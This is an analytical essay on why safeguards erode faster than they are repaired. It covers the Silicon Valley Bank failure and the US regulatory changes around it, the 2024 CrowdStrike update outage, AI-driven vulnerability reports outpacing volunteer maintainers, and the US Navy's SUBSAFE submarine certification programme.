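After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter standards for banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised that threshold to $250 billion, though the Fed could still apply the standards to banks above $100 billion. Within about two months, the Fed also raised the size at which a bank got a specialised large-bank supervision team from $50 billion to $100 billion. SVB had just passed $50 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review, led by its vice chair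 for supervision, Michael Barr, estimates that this delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years.

In October 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into categories and gave those of SVB's size lighter capital and liquidity rules, with long periods to adjust. SVB passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, but its first Fed stress test was not due until 2024.

Supervisors also changed their approach. Staff told Barr's team they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required this. In 2021 supervisors dropped a planned enforcement agreement over SVB's information technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Scheduled hours for examining SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

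Some of SVB's safeguards stayed the same while the bank grew. Examiners who were used to smaller banks judged its funding by a measure that counted its huge uninsured accounts as stable, and in May 2021 they rated its liquidity "strong." That year a new team of about 20 people replaced the previous team of eight, but it hesitated to reverse the good ratings so soon after inheriting them.

The new team issued six findings on liquidity in November 2021 and three on management in May 2022, but SVB's first downgrade since 2017 did not come until that August. Supervisors then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement to force the bank to fix its problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it. By then SVB had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

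SVB's managers also made its warning signs less useful. The bank had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers dealt with a breach by changing the model's assumptions. When SVB repeatedly failed its internal liquidity test later that year, they arranged more funding but also adopted easier assumptions. They removed hedges that would have paid out as rates rose, to help short-term profits. For most of 2022, the bank had no chief risk officer.

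### From announcement to guarantee in five days

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 March | SVB announces that it has sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wants to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Silvergate, another bank, says it will close. |
| Thursday 9 March | Customers ask for about $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. |
| Thursday evening to Friday morning | SVB tells supervisors that it expects to lose over $100 billion more on Friday. |
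| Friday 10 March | California closes SVB. Depositors at other banks begin to run. |
| Sunday 12 March | Regulators close Signature Bank in New York and guarantee every deposit at both banks. |
| Monday 13 March | Nineteen banks suffer runs. |

Spread over a ten-hour day, Thursday's withdrawals came to $4.2 billion an hour, or more than $1 million a second. They equalled 2.7 times the bank's capital, according to figures in the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General. Together with the requests expected on Friday, they would have taken about 85% of deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008.

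SVB could in principle have borrowed from the Fed against its bonds, but it had not tested this during 2022 or placed enough collateral where it could borrow against it. Banking Exchange's *FDIC Assumes Control of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that SVB tried to move collateral during the run, with regulators' help, but still could not meet its payments to the Fed. Barr's team thought better preparation would probably have made the failure more orderly without preventing it.

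About 94% of SVB's deposits were above the insurance limit, compared with 41% at other large banks. *Dissecting Depositor Flight*, a 2026 staff study from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), later examined individual accounts. SVB's top depositors, those with more than about $49 million, held 39% of deposits, and 74% of them ran, according to Banking Dive. The insurance worked for fully insured depositors, who generally stayed.

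More than half of the money belonged to start-ups with venture capital, many of which shared investors, so thousands of separate accounts behaved like a few. In the beta-factor model's terms, a single rumour could be a common cause of withdrawals. The Fed thought in 2023 that social media had fuelled the run. A later analysis, done for a review the Fed had commissioned (described below), found that 96% of the relevant posts appeared after the failure was inevitable. If so, private contact between investors probably mattered more than social media.

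#### How the run spread and stopped

Cipriani and colleagues used confidential records of payments between banks to identify other banks that suffered runs. They classed a bank as having suffered a run if its net outflow on any day from 9 to 14 March was more than five standard deviations above its usual level. Twenty-two banks met the test, and some lost 10% of their assets in a day. Much of the money went to the largest banks. Weak capital and large uninsured deposits made a run more likely, but many banks with weaker finances escaped one. Banks with publicly traded shares were more vulnerable, perhaps because depositors could all see a falling share price at once and infer what the others might be thinking. That fits Diamond and Dybvig's account of a run as a problem of expectations.

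Nineteen of the runs came on the Monday after the guarantee, so it did not immediately stop large depositors from withdrawing. The guarantee formally covered only SVB and Signature, and customers of other banks had to guess whether the government would protect them too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that withdrawals from banks outside the 25 largest slowed that week and stabilised the next. The GAO thought the guarantee had probably helped but could not say what would have happened without it.

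The Fed also announced a programme that lent to banks against the full face value of their bonds, even if the market price was lower. Banks therefore did not have to sell bonds at a loss to repay depositors. Such forced sales make waiting dangerous in the ten-depositor example. Surviving banks mostly borrowed from the Fed or from Federal Home Loan Banks, which are government-sponsored lenders, instead of selling bonds. On average, they had regained their lost deposits by the end of June, but had to pay higher interest. Connections between institutions spread both the trouble and the help, as in the power grid that Korkali and colleagues simulated.

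Help from other banks was not always enough to prevent a failure. Eleven large banks put $30 billion into First Republic, according to American Banker's *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023*, but it still failed on 1 May.

The guarantee shows that safeguards can sometimes be strengthened quickly. Officials extended it over a weekend because it required a promise rather than new equipment or training. But SVB's failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, and GAO warned of moral hazard, meaning that depositors who expect a rescue have less reason to avoid risky banks. The guarantee may therefore have weakened another safeguard, depositors' scrutiny of their banks.

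### Did the eased rules cause the failure?

Every major inquiry puts the bank's managers first. They disagree about what came next.

Barr's review attributes the failure partly to the eased rules and the softer approach to supervision. It also concedes that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", as quoted in RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The figures support this. Under the old rules, SVB would have had to count losses on bonds it was ready to sell, which would have lowered its reported capital by $1.9 billion. But those rules also ignored the $15 billion loss on the bonds it meant to keep. SVB would also have been 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17% short in February. Meeting that requirement would not have covered a run on 85% of deposits. A stress test might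 not have helped much either, since the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed that long-term interest rates would fall.

Stricter rules could still have mattered earlier by making the bank hold different bonds or grow more slowly, but this is harder to test. The Fed's reviewers note that SVB might have stayed just small enough to avoid the rules.

The inspector general's report attributes more of the failure to supervisors. The Fed had placed SVB's parent company on a watch list for interest-rate risk in June 2022, but examiners did not focus on the bonds. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, points out that the inspector general blames the 2018 law only for reduced supervision while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The firm also cites a group led by Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, which thought supervisors should have noticed such basic mistakes without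 special standards. Randal Quarles, who ran supervision at the Fed until October 2021, says he told staff to stop chasing routine matters and focus on dangers such as interest rates, and he sees the 31 findings as proof that they did not listen. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a long list of findings can hide an urgent one, just as the constant alarms at Three Mile Island obscured the important ones.

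The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* blames inflation and the Fed's rate increases rather than the 2018 law. Higher rates contributed to losses across the industry, but they can't explain why SVB failed when most banks survived.

In 2026 the Fed's new vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, announced the first results of a review by the consultancy Starling. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that the review found supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's weaknesses by March 2022. Examiners had thought it safer for themselves to do nothing than to act wrongly. The review cleared the 2018 law and Quarles of blame. In November Bowman reported a second set of findings, which said that staff had taken substantial action but that it failed because the Fed's board in Washington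 and its regional banks shared responsibility without clearly dividing it.

The Fed had not published the full report when Bowman announced the first results, so the report's reasoning is hard to check. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Bowman of hiring "partisan friends" to rewrite history. Warren and two colleagues had already objected that Bowman had voted for the deregulation under review (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*, 2026). The earlier review also had a conflict of interest, since Fed staff were assessing their own institution, and they had only seven weeks between the bank's failure and publication.

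Bowman's argument that Quarles left before the weaknesses became most apparent in 2022 is an unconvincing defence of him, because SVB had bought most of its bonds by then, and staff can keep habits after the person who encouraged them has gone. The best-supported criticism of the eased rules, on which Barr's review and the inspector general largely agree, is that they postponed closer supervision during the years of fastest growth. But by late 2021 the specialised team was in place and had found serious problems, and no rule stopped it from acting faster. The 2018 law therefore seems to have contributed to the failure, but probably less than the managers' choices or the supervisors' delay.

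### Repair and reversal, 2023–2026

In July 2023 the Fed and two other agencies proposed new capital rules, known as the Basel III endgame after the international agreement behind them. The rules would again have made banks with at least $100 billion in assets count losses on bonds they were ready to sell. Banks fought the proposal, and in September 2024 Barr announced a much milder version. The agencies had still not adopted any version by 30 November 2026, though Bowman expected to finish the current one shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

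The easing took about 17 months, from the 2018 law to the final rules of 2019, whereas the repair had already taken 40 months. This is one of the fairer comparisons between weakening and strengthening, because both involved rule changes by the same agencies, and it supports the asymmetry. The repair was slower because the Fed lacked agreement that it should tighten the rules, not because stricter rules are harder to write. It could have restored tougher standards for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets without asking Congress.

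The emergency loan programme stopped lending in March 2024, as planned. The insurance limit remained $250,000, and Congress was still debating changes to deposit insurance in May 2026.

The Fed has changed supervision more than it has changed the rules. Bowman cut its supervision division by about 30%. She also ordered examination teams to report every month on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. These reports address examiners' fear of acting wrongly by passing doubtful cases to someone senior, but a much smaller staff may not be able to find those cases.

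On 30 September 2026 the Fed finalised changes to its stress tests. It will publish its models and scenarios for comment each year and average the latest two results when setting a bank's extra capital. If a bank's estimated loss rises from 3% to 5%, its requirement will at first reflect a loss of 4%. Averaging slows increases and decreases in the requirement equally, so it does not favour weaker safeguards, but it would delay the response to a bank deteriorating as quickly as SVB did. Publishing the models lets outsiders find mistakes but also helps banks arrange their assets to pass.

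### Banks that share an AI model

SVB's depositors were alike because they worked in one industry, and banks could become alike by using the same AI. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study AI agents, which are AI models that take actions such as making payments instead of only giving advice. They worry about a monoculture, in which many agents run on the same model and share its faults.

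A standard formula shows why adding more agents may not help. Suppose *N* agents make errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*).

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero, and 100 agents cut the variance by 99%. If ρ is 0.2, they cut it by only 79%, and no number of agents can cut it by more than 80%. Nagaraj and Lee call the variance that can't be removed a systemic floor. It has the same origin as the shared failures in the beta-factor model. A bad update to the common model could affect every bank at once, much as the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 spread quickly through shared software.

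Their agents can also respond to one another. If each agent becomes more likely to act when others do, they can fail together even without a shared fault, especially if this tendency grows under stress. Agents managing companies' cash could cause a bank run if each withdrew money because it expected the others to.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention or less dependence on a single model can reduce the minimum level of irreversible harm, and that monitoring cannot. Separating groups of agents slows contagion but leaves the shared fault in place. Nagaraj and Lee also expect banks to spend too little on prevention, since each bank pays the full cost of its own precautions while others get part of the benefit. Attackers have the opposite incentive, because one weakness in a popular model gives access to many banks.

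The conclusion about monitoring depends on the assumption that nobody can review an irreversible action in time to stop it. That may be true of very fast trading, but a bank can often require a person to approve a large payment first, if it accepts the delay. The numbers in the models are illustrative, and measuring how strongly the errors of real banks' agents are correlated is left to later work. Using models from different developers would help only if that correlation is low, and models trained on similar data may well make similar mistakes.

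## The CrowdStrike update failure, 2024

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to computers running its Falcon software, which detects and blocks attacks. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows PCs and servers, according to *Microsoft's new Windows Resiliency Initiative aims to avoid another CrowdStrike incident* (Warren, 2024). The safeguard caused the harm, whereas over the Potomac and at Fukushima, safeguards failed to stop a danger that came from somewhere else. The update reached users through the same channel that normally kept them protected.

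### One field too many

CrowdStrike updates Falcon by releasing new versions of the sensor, the program that runs on each computer, and by sending out small files that specify which suspicious behaviour the existing sensor should look for. These files let the company respond to a new kind of attack without changing the sensor. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes them as configuration data, not code.

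In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor version with a new template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. The template defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This mismatch caused no crashes for five months because every file that used the template had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent a file that required a specific value in that field. When the sensor tried to read it, it accessed memory past the end of the 20-value list and crashed Windows.

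Several checks could have caught the mismatch or made it harmless.

| Check | Why it didn't help | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the number of fields when building the sensor | CrowdStrike had no such check | In use from 27 July |
| Tests during development | They used a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests now try a specific value in every field |
| Stress test of the template | It used an entry that matched anything | CrowdStrike now tests every new entry |
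| Validator that inspects each file before release | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values | New checks due by 19 August |
| Limit on how far the sensor can read | Missing | Added on 25 July, and due on older sensors by 9 August |
| Staged release | CrowdStrike did not use it for these files | Added |

The development tests, the stress test and the first few files sent to customers all used wildcards, so none of them could reveal the fault, however often they succeeded. The validator relied on the same mistaken count as the template. Microsoft's certification programme tested each new sensor version, but only with the files that existed at the time. Counting these as separate layers of protection would have been the same mistake as counting seven safeguards over the Potomac.

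One test with a specific value in the 21st field would have exposed the weakness, which was hidden only because nobody had looked for it. Adding the missing limit on reading would have prevented the crash on its own, so the case does not support the claim that weakening one safeguard matters more than strengthening one.

### Seventy-eight minutes and ten days

Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware. Windows closes an ordinary program that has a serious error, but it stops the whole computer if the error is in kernel software. Security companies accept this risk because a program in the kernel can watch everything on the machine and block a malicious file before it is saved. Falcon also starts early to catch malware that tries to start first.

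That early start made the failure much harder to repair. An affected computer loaded the faulty file again each time it restarted, often before it could download a correction. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes more than 8 million machines stuck in restart loops. Computers running Linux or macOS do not use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

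CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file. On many of the others, someone had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a long recovery key. If a company had 10,000 crashed computers and 50 technicians, and each repair took 15 minutes, the work would take 50 hours, or more than six ordinary working days.

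Many systems were back within hours. By the evening of 29 July, more than ten days after the update, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery looks nearly complete. But it includes sensors on computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers still offline may have been higher than 1%.

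CrowdStrike could withdraw the file about as easily as it had sent it, but recovery was slow because the crash had cut computers off from the channel that could have delivered a fix. As in the network models with hysteresis, removing the cause was not enough to undo the failure.

### Airlines and hospitals

The disruption spread further where an organisation needed many computers working at once. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main competitors recovered sooner. Besides restarting its computers, Delta had to work out where its crews were and match them to aircraft, and its crew-tracking software fell behind as the cancellations piled up. Delta and CrowdStrike have blamed each other for the length of the disruption. The other airlines' faster recovery suggests that an organisation's own systems mattered a good deal, even though the fault came from outside.

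Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found disrupted services at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they had monitored. More than 200 of the services directly concerned patient care, such as access to medical records. The researchers observed the hospitals' networks from outside, so they could not confirm that CrowdStrike caused every disruption, and they did not measure harm to patients.

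The outage cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion, Geller reported in Cybersecurity Dive. That total can't be divided neatly between the faulty file and the recovery time.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a company sends a change to a small share of users first and to more users only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, the file would have disabled about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. The company needed 78 minutes to withdraw the file, so a two-hour pause after the first stage would have been long enough to withdraw it before the next.

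Unlike the others, this safeguard doesn't require anyone to predict the fault. The validator could catch only mistakes that its designers had foreseen, but people would notice a group of crashed computers whatever the cause. CrowdStrike's customers could already get some of this protection by choosing to run an older version of the sensor, but that choice did not apply to the small files.

Staged release is less effective against rare faults. If an update crashes 1 computer in 10,000, a first group of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of showing at least one crash. By the rule of three, the group would need about 30,000 computers for a 95% chance. Some faults also take days to appear, and the company may have moved on to the next stage by then.

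Waiting has a cost too, since computers in the last group go without the newest protection while attackers may already be using a new method. CrowdStrike designed the small files to be fast for this reason. For most of them, a delay of a few hours seems worth accepting. An urgent file might justify a shorter delay, but even then a few minutes on a small group would catch a fault that crashes every machine. (Companies can also stage updates to AI models, where faults may be harder to see than a crash.)

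CrowdStrike now tests each new entry on a small group and then sends it to progressively larger groups, pausing at each stage to collect data. It can withdraw the entry if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to install these files, though they lose some protection if they wait too long.

### A month for CrowdStrike, 28 months for Microsoft

CrowdStrike planned to finish its main software repairs within a month. Microsoft took much longer to offer security products an alternative to the kernel access that Windows gives them.

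In November 2024, Microsoft launched the Windows Resiliency Initiative and, as Geller reports, said it would require security companies to release updates gradually. Companies in its partner programme commit to testing how they would respond to an incident, according to SecurityWeek. In June 2025, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that in July some of these companies would get a private preview of a system for running security products outside the kernel. The system became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, almost 28 months after the failure, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026).

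The system is available, but security products may not have moved to it yet. Maldonado (2026) reports in *Microsoft cierra el kernel de Windows a los antivirus* that Microsoft's Defender, ESET's software and Falcon have dates for the change. Microsoft says the system reduces reliance on the kernel but doesn't end it. In 2024 CrowdStrike said that much work remained before a strong security product could do without a kernel driver.

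The 28 months are weak evidence that safeguards strengthen more slowly than they weaken, because this weakness also developed slowly, as security products came to depend on the kernel over many years. The two schedules do suggest why some repairs take longer than others. CrowdStrike could correct its own code, but Microsoft had to redesign part of Windows without making security products easier to disable, and competing companies then had to rebuild their products around the new design.

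To speed up recovery, Microsoft also developed quick machine recovery, which lets a computer that can't start properly connect to the internet and download a fix. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services* reported that Microsoft planned to release it generally in summer 2025. If it works in a similar emergency, it could save technicians from visiting millions of machines. It also makes recovery depend on Microsoft's own service, which is a reasonable trade-off if that service fails independently of the security software.

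John Snyder, who runs an IT company in North Carolina, told CRN that businesses might need other companies' security products less if Microsoft's became powerful enough. That would remove some third-party risk, but more computers would then rely on the same defences, so a single faulty update could affect more of them.

### Coupling asymmetry

In *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026), Tamanna and Uddin use the term "coupling asymmetry" for the mismatch between shared exposure and scattered repair. They study construction software, which people use to design buildings, plan projects and monitor sites. Many of these programs contain the same ready-made components, so a flaw in one component can expose all of them at once. But construction projects bring together temporary teams from many firms, and no one can organise the repair for everybody.

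The study selected 904 construction projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. A scanner could read the component lists of 494 of them, and in 395 (80%) it found at least one component version with a published security flaw. The typical affected project had 50 such flaws. Flawed versions of two components, one for styling web pages and one for handling internet addresses, appeared in 69% of the affected projects, and flawed versions of ten components appeared in 90%.

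These figures support the idea that exposure is shared. They don't show that an attacker could use the flaws, since a program may contain a faulty component without running the faulty part. The projects also aren't a random sample of construction software. The idea that the response is scattered and slow remains a hypothesis, because Tamanna and Uddin did not measure how construction firms respond or how long repairs take.

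A shared component can spread a repair as well as a flaw, provided that each project installs the new version. Only 16 of the scanned projects had a tool that proposes component updates automatically, but those projects were much less likely to contain a known flaw. Their maintainers may simply have been more careful in general. Earlier research cited by Tamanna and Uddin found that developers accepted most automatic security updates, often within a day.

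The CrowdStrike failure fits the pattern of quick weakening and slow recovery better than construction software does. CrowdStrike exposed millions of computers to a faulty file within minutes, and thousands of IT departments then had to repair them separately. This was a common-cause failure, because the computers failed together after receiving the same file and did not infect one another. Cascading failures came later, in systems such as Delta's crew scheduling.

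### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

AI has widened the gap between finding software flaws and fixing them. In April 2026 Anthropic, maker of the Claude AI models, launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its models to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

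VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger as of 2 November, and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). These counts make it look as if maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the flaws they received. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000 between September and November, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

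The count of 217 understates repairs. On its dashboard for the same date, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, notes that the 217 are only the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. The dashboard's count of patched flaws had been 421 in early September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so it rose by 208 while the ledger added 15.

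Even the better figure doesn't measure how quickly maintainers repair flaws. Suppose they fix every flaw exactly two months after receiving it. If 375 reports arrive at the end of each month for four months, they will have fixed half of the 1,500 by the time the last batch arrives. If the batches are instead 100, 200, 400 and 800, the maintainers will have fixed only 20% by then, despite working just as quickly. Measuring repair speed would require the date of each report and each fix, and the age of every flaw still open. The ledger's dates are of limited help because Anthropic updates it in large batches.

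Some reports also need no repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the findings to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by the time of VulnCheck's review. They judged that 19 were not security flaws and the other six were minor. A flaw that counts as patched may also remain on millions of computers whose owners haven't installed the new version.

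The backlog is growing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. By November, the number of reports without a known patch had risen from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Much of the delay comes before flaws are reported, since Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws and most had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the limit is how many findings people can check.

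Large companies may be coping better. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These examples come from Anthropic and its partners, which benefit if the project looks successful. Still, paid engineers can plausibly keep up more easily than volunteers.

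The flaws in the backlog were already in the software before the AI found them, so finding them didn't make the software less safe. The danger is that attackers can find them with similar tools. So far there is little sign of this among the flaws Anthropic has found. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to the company and knew of only two that attackers had used.

Researchers usually keep a new flaw private for around 90 days while the maintainers fix it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to allow 30 days for serious flaws (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). A shorter deadline may speed up repairs and leave attackers less time to find the same flaws. But it also leaves maintainers less time to test each fix and release it in stages, and flaws that volunteers don't fix by the deadline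 will become public sooner.

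## The US Navy's submarine safety programme since 1963

On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people aboard. In response, the Navy created SUBSAFE, which certifies submarines as fit to dive. No certified submarine has sunk since. A leak at depth leaves a crew very little time to respond, and SUBSAFE has had more than sixty years to decay, so its record is the strongest case against the idea that interdependent safeguards weaken more easily than they strengthen.

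### Thresher and the first repairs

Nobody knows exactly why Thresher sank. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), testimony to Congress by the officer responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements, gives the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment to stop the flooding. Salt spray caused short circuits, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew's other way to surface was to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system apparently froze and blocked the pipes.

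Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect kind. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the submarine. Fourteen per cent were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. The Navy let the submarine sail without repairing the weakness the inspectors had found.

After the sinking, the Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. This restriction came first because it needed no new equipment, as with the airspace over the Potomac. The Navy created SUBSAFE 54 days after the loss and issued the programme's requirements that December. It changed them 37 times over the next 11 years.

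### Counting the losses

Sullivan counts 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, counts 15, or about one every three years in either case. At that rate, the Navy would have lost another 21 in the 63 years since Thresher. It has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

That comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because losses had already become rarer. Leveson's list has only three after the Second World War, in 1949, 1958 and 1963, or about one every six years. At that rate, the Navy would still have lost about ten more submarines by now. Britain and France have never lost a nuclear submarine either, so better boats and better training probably explain part of the improvement.

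Scorpion was not certified. According to Leveson, it was due for a major overhaul in 1967, but the Navy was under Cold War pressure to keep submarines at sea. The Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, allowed a shorter overhaul and postponed the SUBSAFE inspections. Scorpion never got the central valve controls or the improved system for emptying the ballast tanks that the Navy had judged necessary after Thresher. SUBSAFE contributed to the problem because its demand for better components had made parts such as seawater piping scarce.

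Leveson thinks one of Scorpion's own torpedoes most likely exploded inside the submarine, though the cause is still disputed. Sullivan says SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. If so, it is fair to leave Scorpion out when judging whether certification works, but the same reasoning would also exclude some of the earlier losses, at least six of which followed collisions. Scorpion still counts against the Navy's ability to make every submarine comply, because the Navy had bypassed its new safeguard within four years.

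The record is also too short to show that the risk of losing a certified submarine is close to zero. By the rule of three, 63 years without such a loss gives 95% confidence that losses happen less than once every 21 years, assuming the risk has stayed constant. Even one loss every 21 years would be much less frequent than before 1963.

### Safeguards that resist weakening

SUBSAFE aims to keep seawater out of submarines and to make sure that a flooded submarine can surface. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and reactors. Leveson argues that this narrow scope makes the strict rules practical, because the Navy applies them only to parts that matter for those two aims. The narrow scope also means that SUBSAFE offers little protection against an exploding torpedo.

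The Navy requires "objective quality evidence" for every covered part, meaning records that someone else can verify, such as a weld form or the result of a pressure test. Without these records, Sullivan says, the Navy will not certify the part, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Estimates of how likely a part is to fail usually don't count, because nobody can verify them. When workers open a certified system for repairs, the people who authorise, perform and test the work must all sign for it. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants the submarine to sail, as it fell on the owners of Japanese reactors after Fukushima.

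Certification can also lapse. Critical parts need inspection at set intervals, and only a shipyard can do some of these inspections. A submarine that waits too long for major maintenance loses its permission to dive. USS Boise was due for an overhaul in 2013, but the shipyards had no room. TWZ reports that it came back from its last deployment in January 2015 and lost its dive certification in 2017, which Army Recognition identifies as its SUBSAFE certification. The Navy awarded a $1.2 billion contract for the overhaul in 2024, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), and then gave up on the submarine in April 2026.

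Boise was an extreme case of a common problem. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2026) counts 8,906 days that attack submarines spent at the pier over ten years because they were no longer certified for normal operations and no shipyard could take them. On average, two or three submarines were idle at any time, at a total cost of about $2 billion. The annual count fell from a peak of 1,518 days in 2022 to 166 in 2025.

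These idle days are expensive, but they may be the best evidence that SUBSAFE resists drift. In Repenning and Sterman's capability trap, skipping maintenance raises output for months, whereas a submarine that has missed too much maintenance cannot operate. The shortage of shipyard space therefore leaves submarines idle, which the Navy has to explain to Congress, instead of eroding the safety margin unnoticed.

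The Navy also divides authority among three offices. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, but they can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved. A third office runs SUBSAFE and checks the other two. Any of the three can halt a certification until someone resolves its objection. This makes it harder for a manager with a deadline to lower a standard. However, all three offices belong to the Navy and depend on its leaders' support, and senior leaders made the decision on Scorpion.

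Everyone who works on SUBSAFE at headquarters, from apprentices to admirals, attends yearly training about the loss of Thresher. They watch a video about it and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The training is meant to replace the fear that fades when nothing goes wrong. Its effect is hard to judge, but the Navy has kept repeating it, whereas the FAA apparently held its workshop on managing threats and errors only once.

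### Faster repairs

Reporting rules and audits do more to help safeguards strengthen faster. A shipyard that finds a significant problem must tell headquarters within 24 hours, giving an initial account of the cause and its response so far. Reports of serious problems go to every organisation responsible for SUBSAFE work, so one shipyard's discovery can prompt repairs at the others.

An audit team has 20 to 30 people, about 80% of them from other SUBSAFE facilities. They look for violations but are not supposed to assign blame, and they take useful methods back to their own workplaces. The programme's directors also meet twice a year to discuss changes. These connections between shipyards help repairs spread, much as a fix to a shared software component can reach every program that uses it.

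Neither Sullivan nor Leveson gives figures for how quickly these repairs happen. Sullivan was defending his own programme, and Leveson credits several people connected with SUBSAFE for much of her information. Their accounts are good evidence of how the programme is supposed to work, but weaker evidence of how well it works day to day.

### Drift and fraud inside the programme

SUBSAFE did weaken over time. In 1984 the Navy ordered an evaluation of the whole programme, and the next year it set up an independent office to enforce the requirements. Auditors found discrepancies, and several components covered by the programme failed or caused incidents. A group of senior experts then found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements.

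Until 1986, auditors examined only individual submarines. After that, they also audited shipyards, contractors and headquarters every two years. The decline had taken up to two decades, but the Navy diagnosed it and changed the audits in about two years, without first losing a submarine. In this case the safeguards strengthened faster than they had weakened, although attitudes probably changed more slowly than the audit rules. The Challenger disaster in January 1986 added urgency, so the reform still depended partly on a catastrophe, though one outside the Navy.

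The new audits did not stop a fraud at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that made steel castings for submarine hulls. The foundry's director of metallurgy falsified strength and toughness tests from 1985 to 2017, according to the Press Herald. The false results covered more than 240 batches, about half of the foundry's castings for the Navy, according to the Justice Department's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022).

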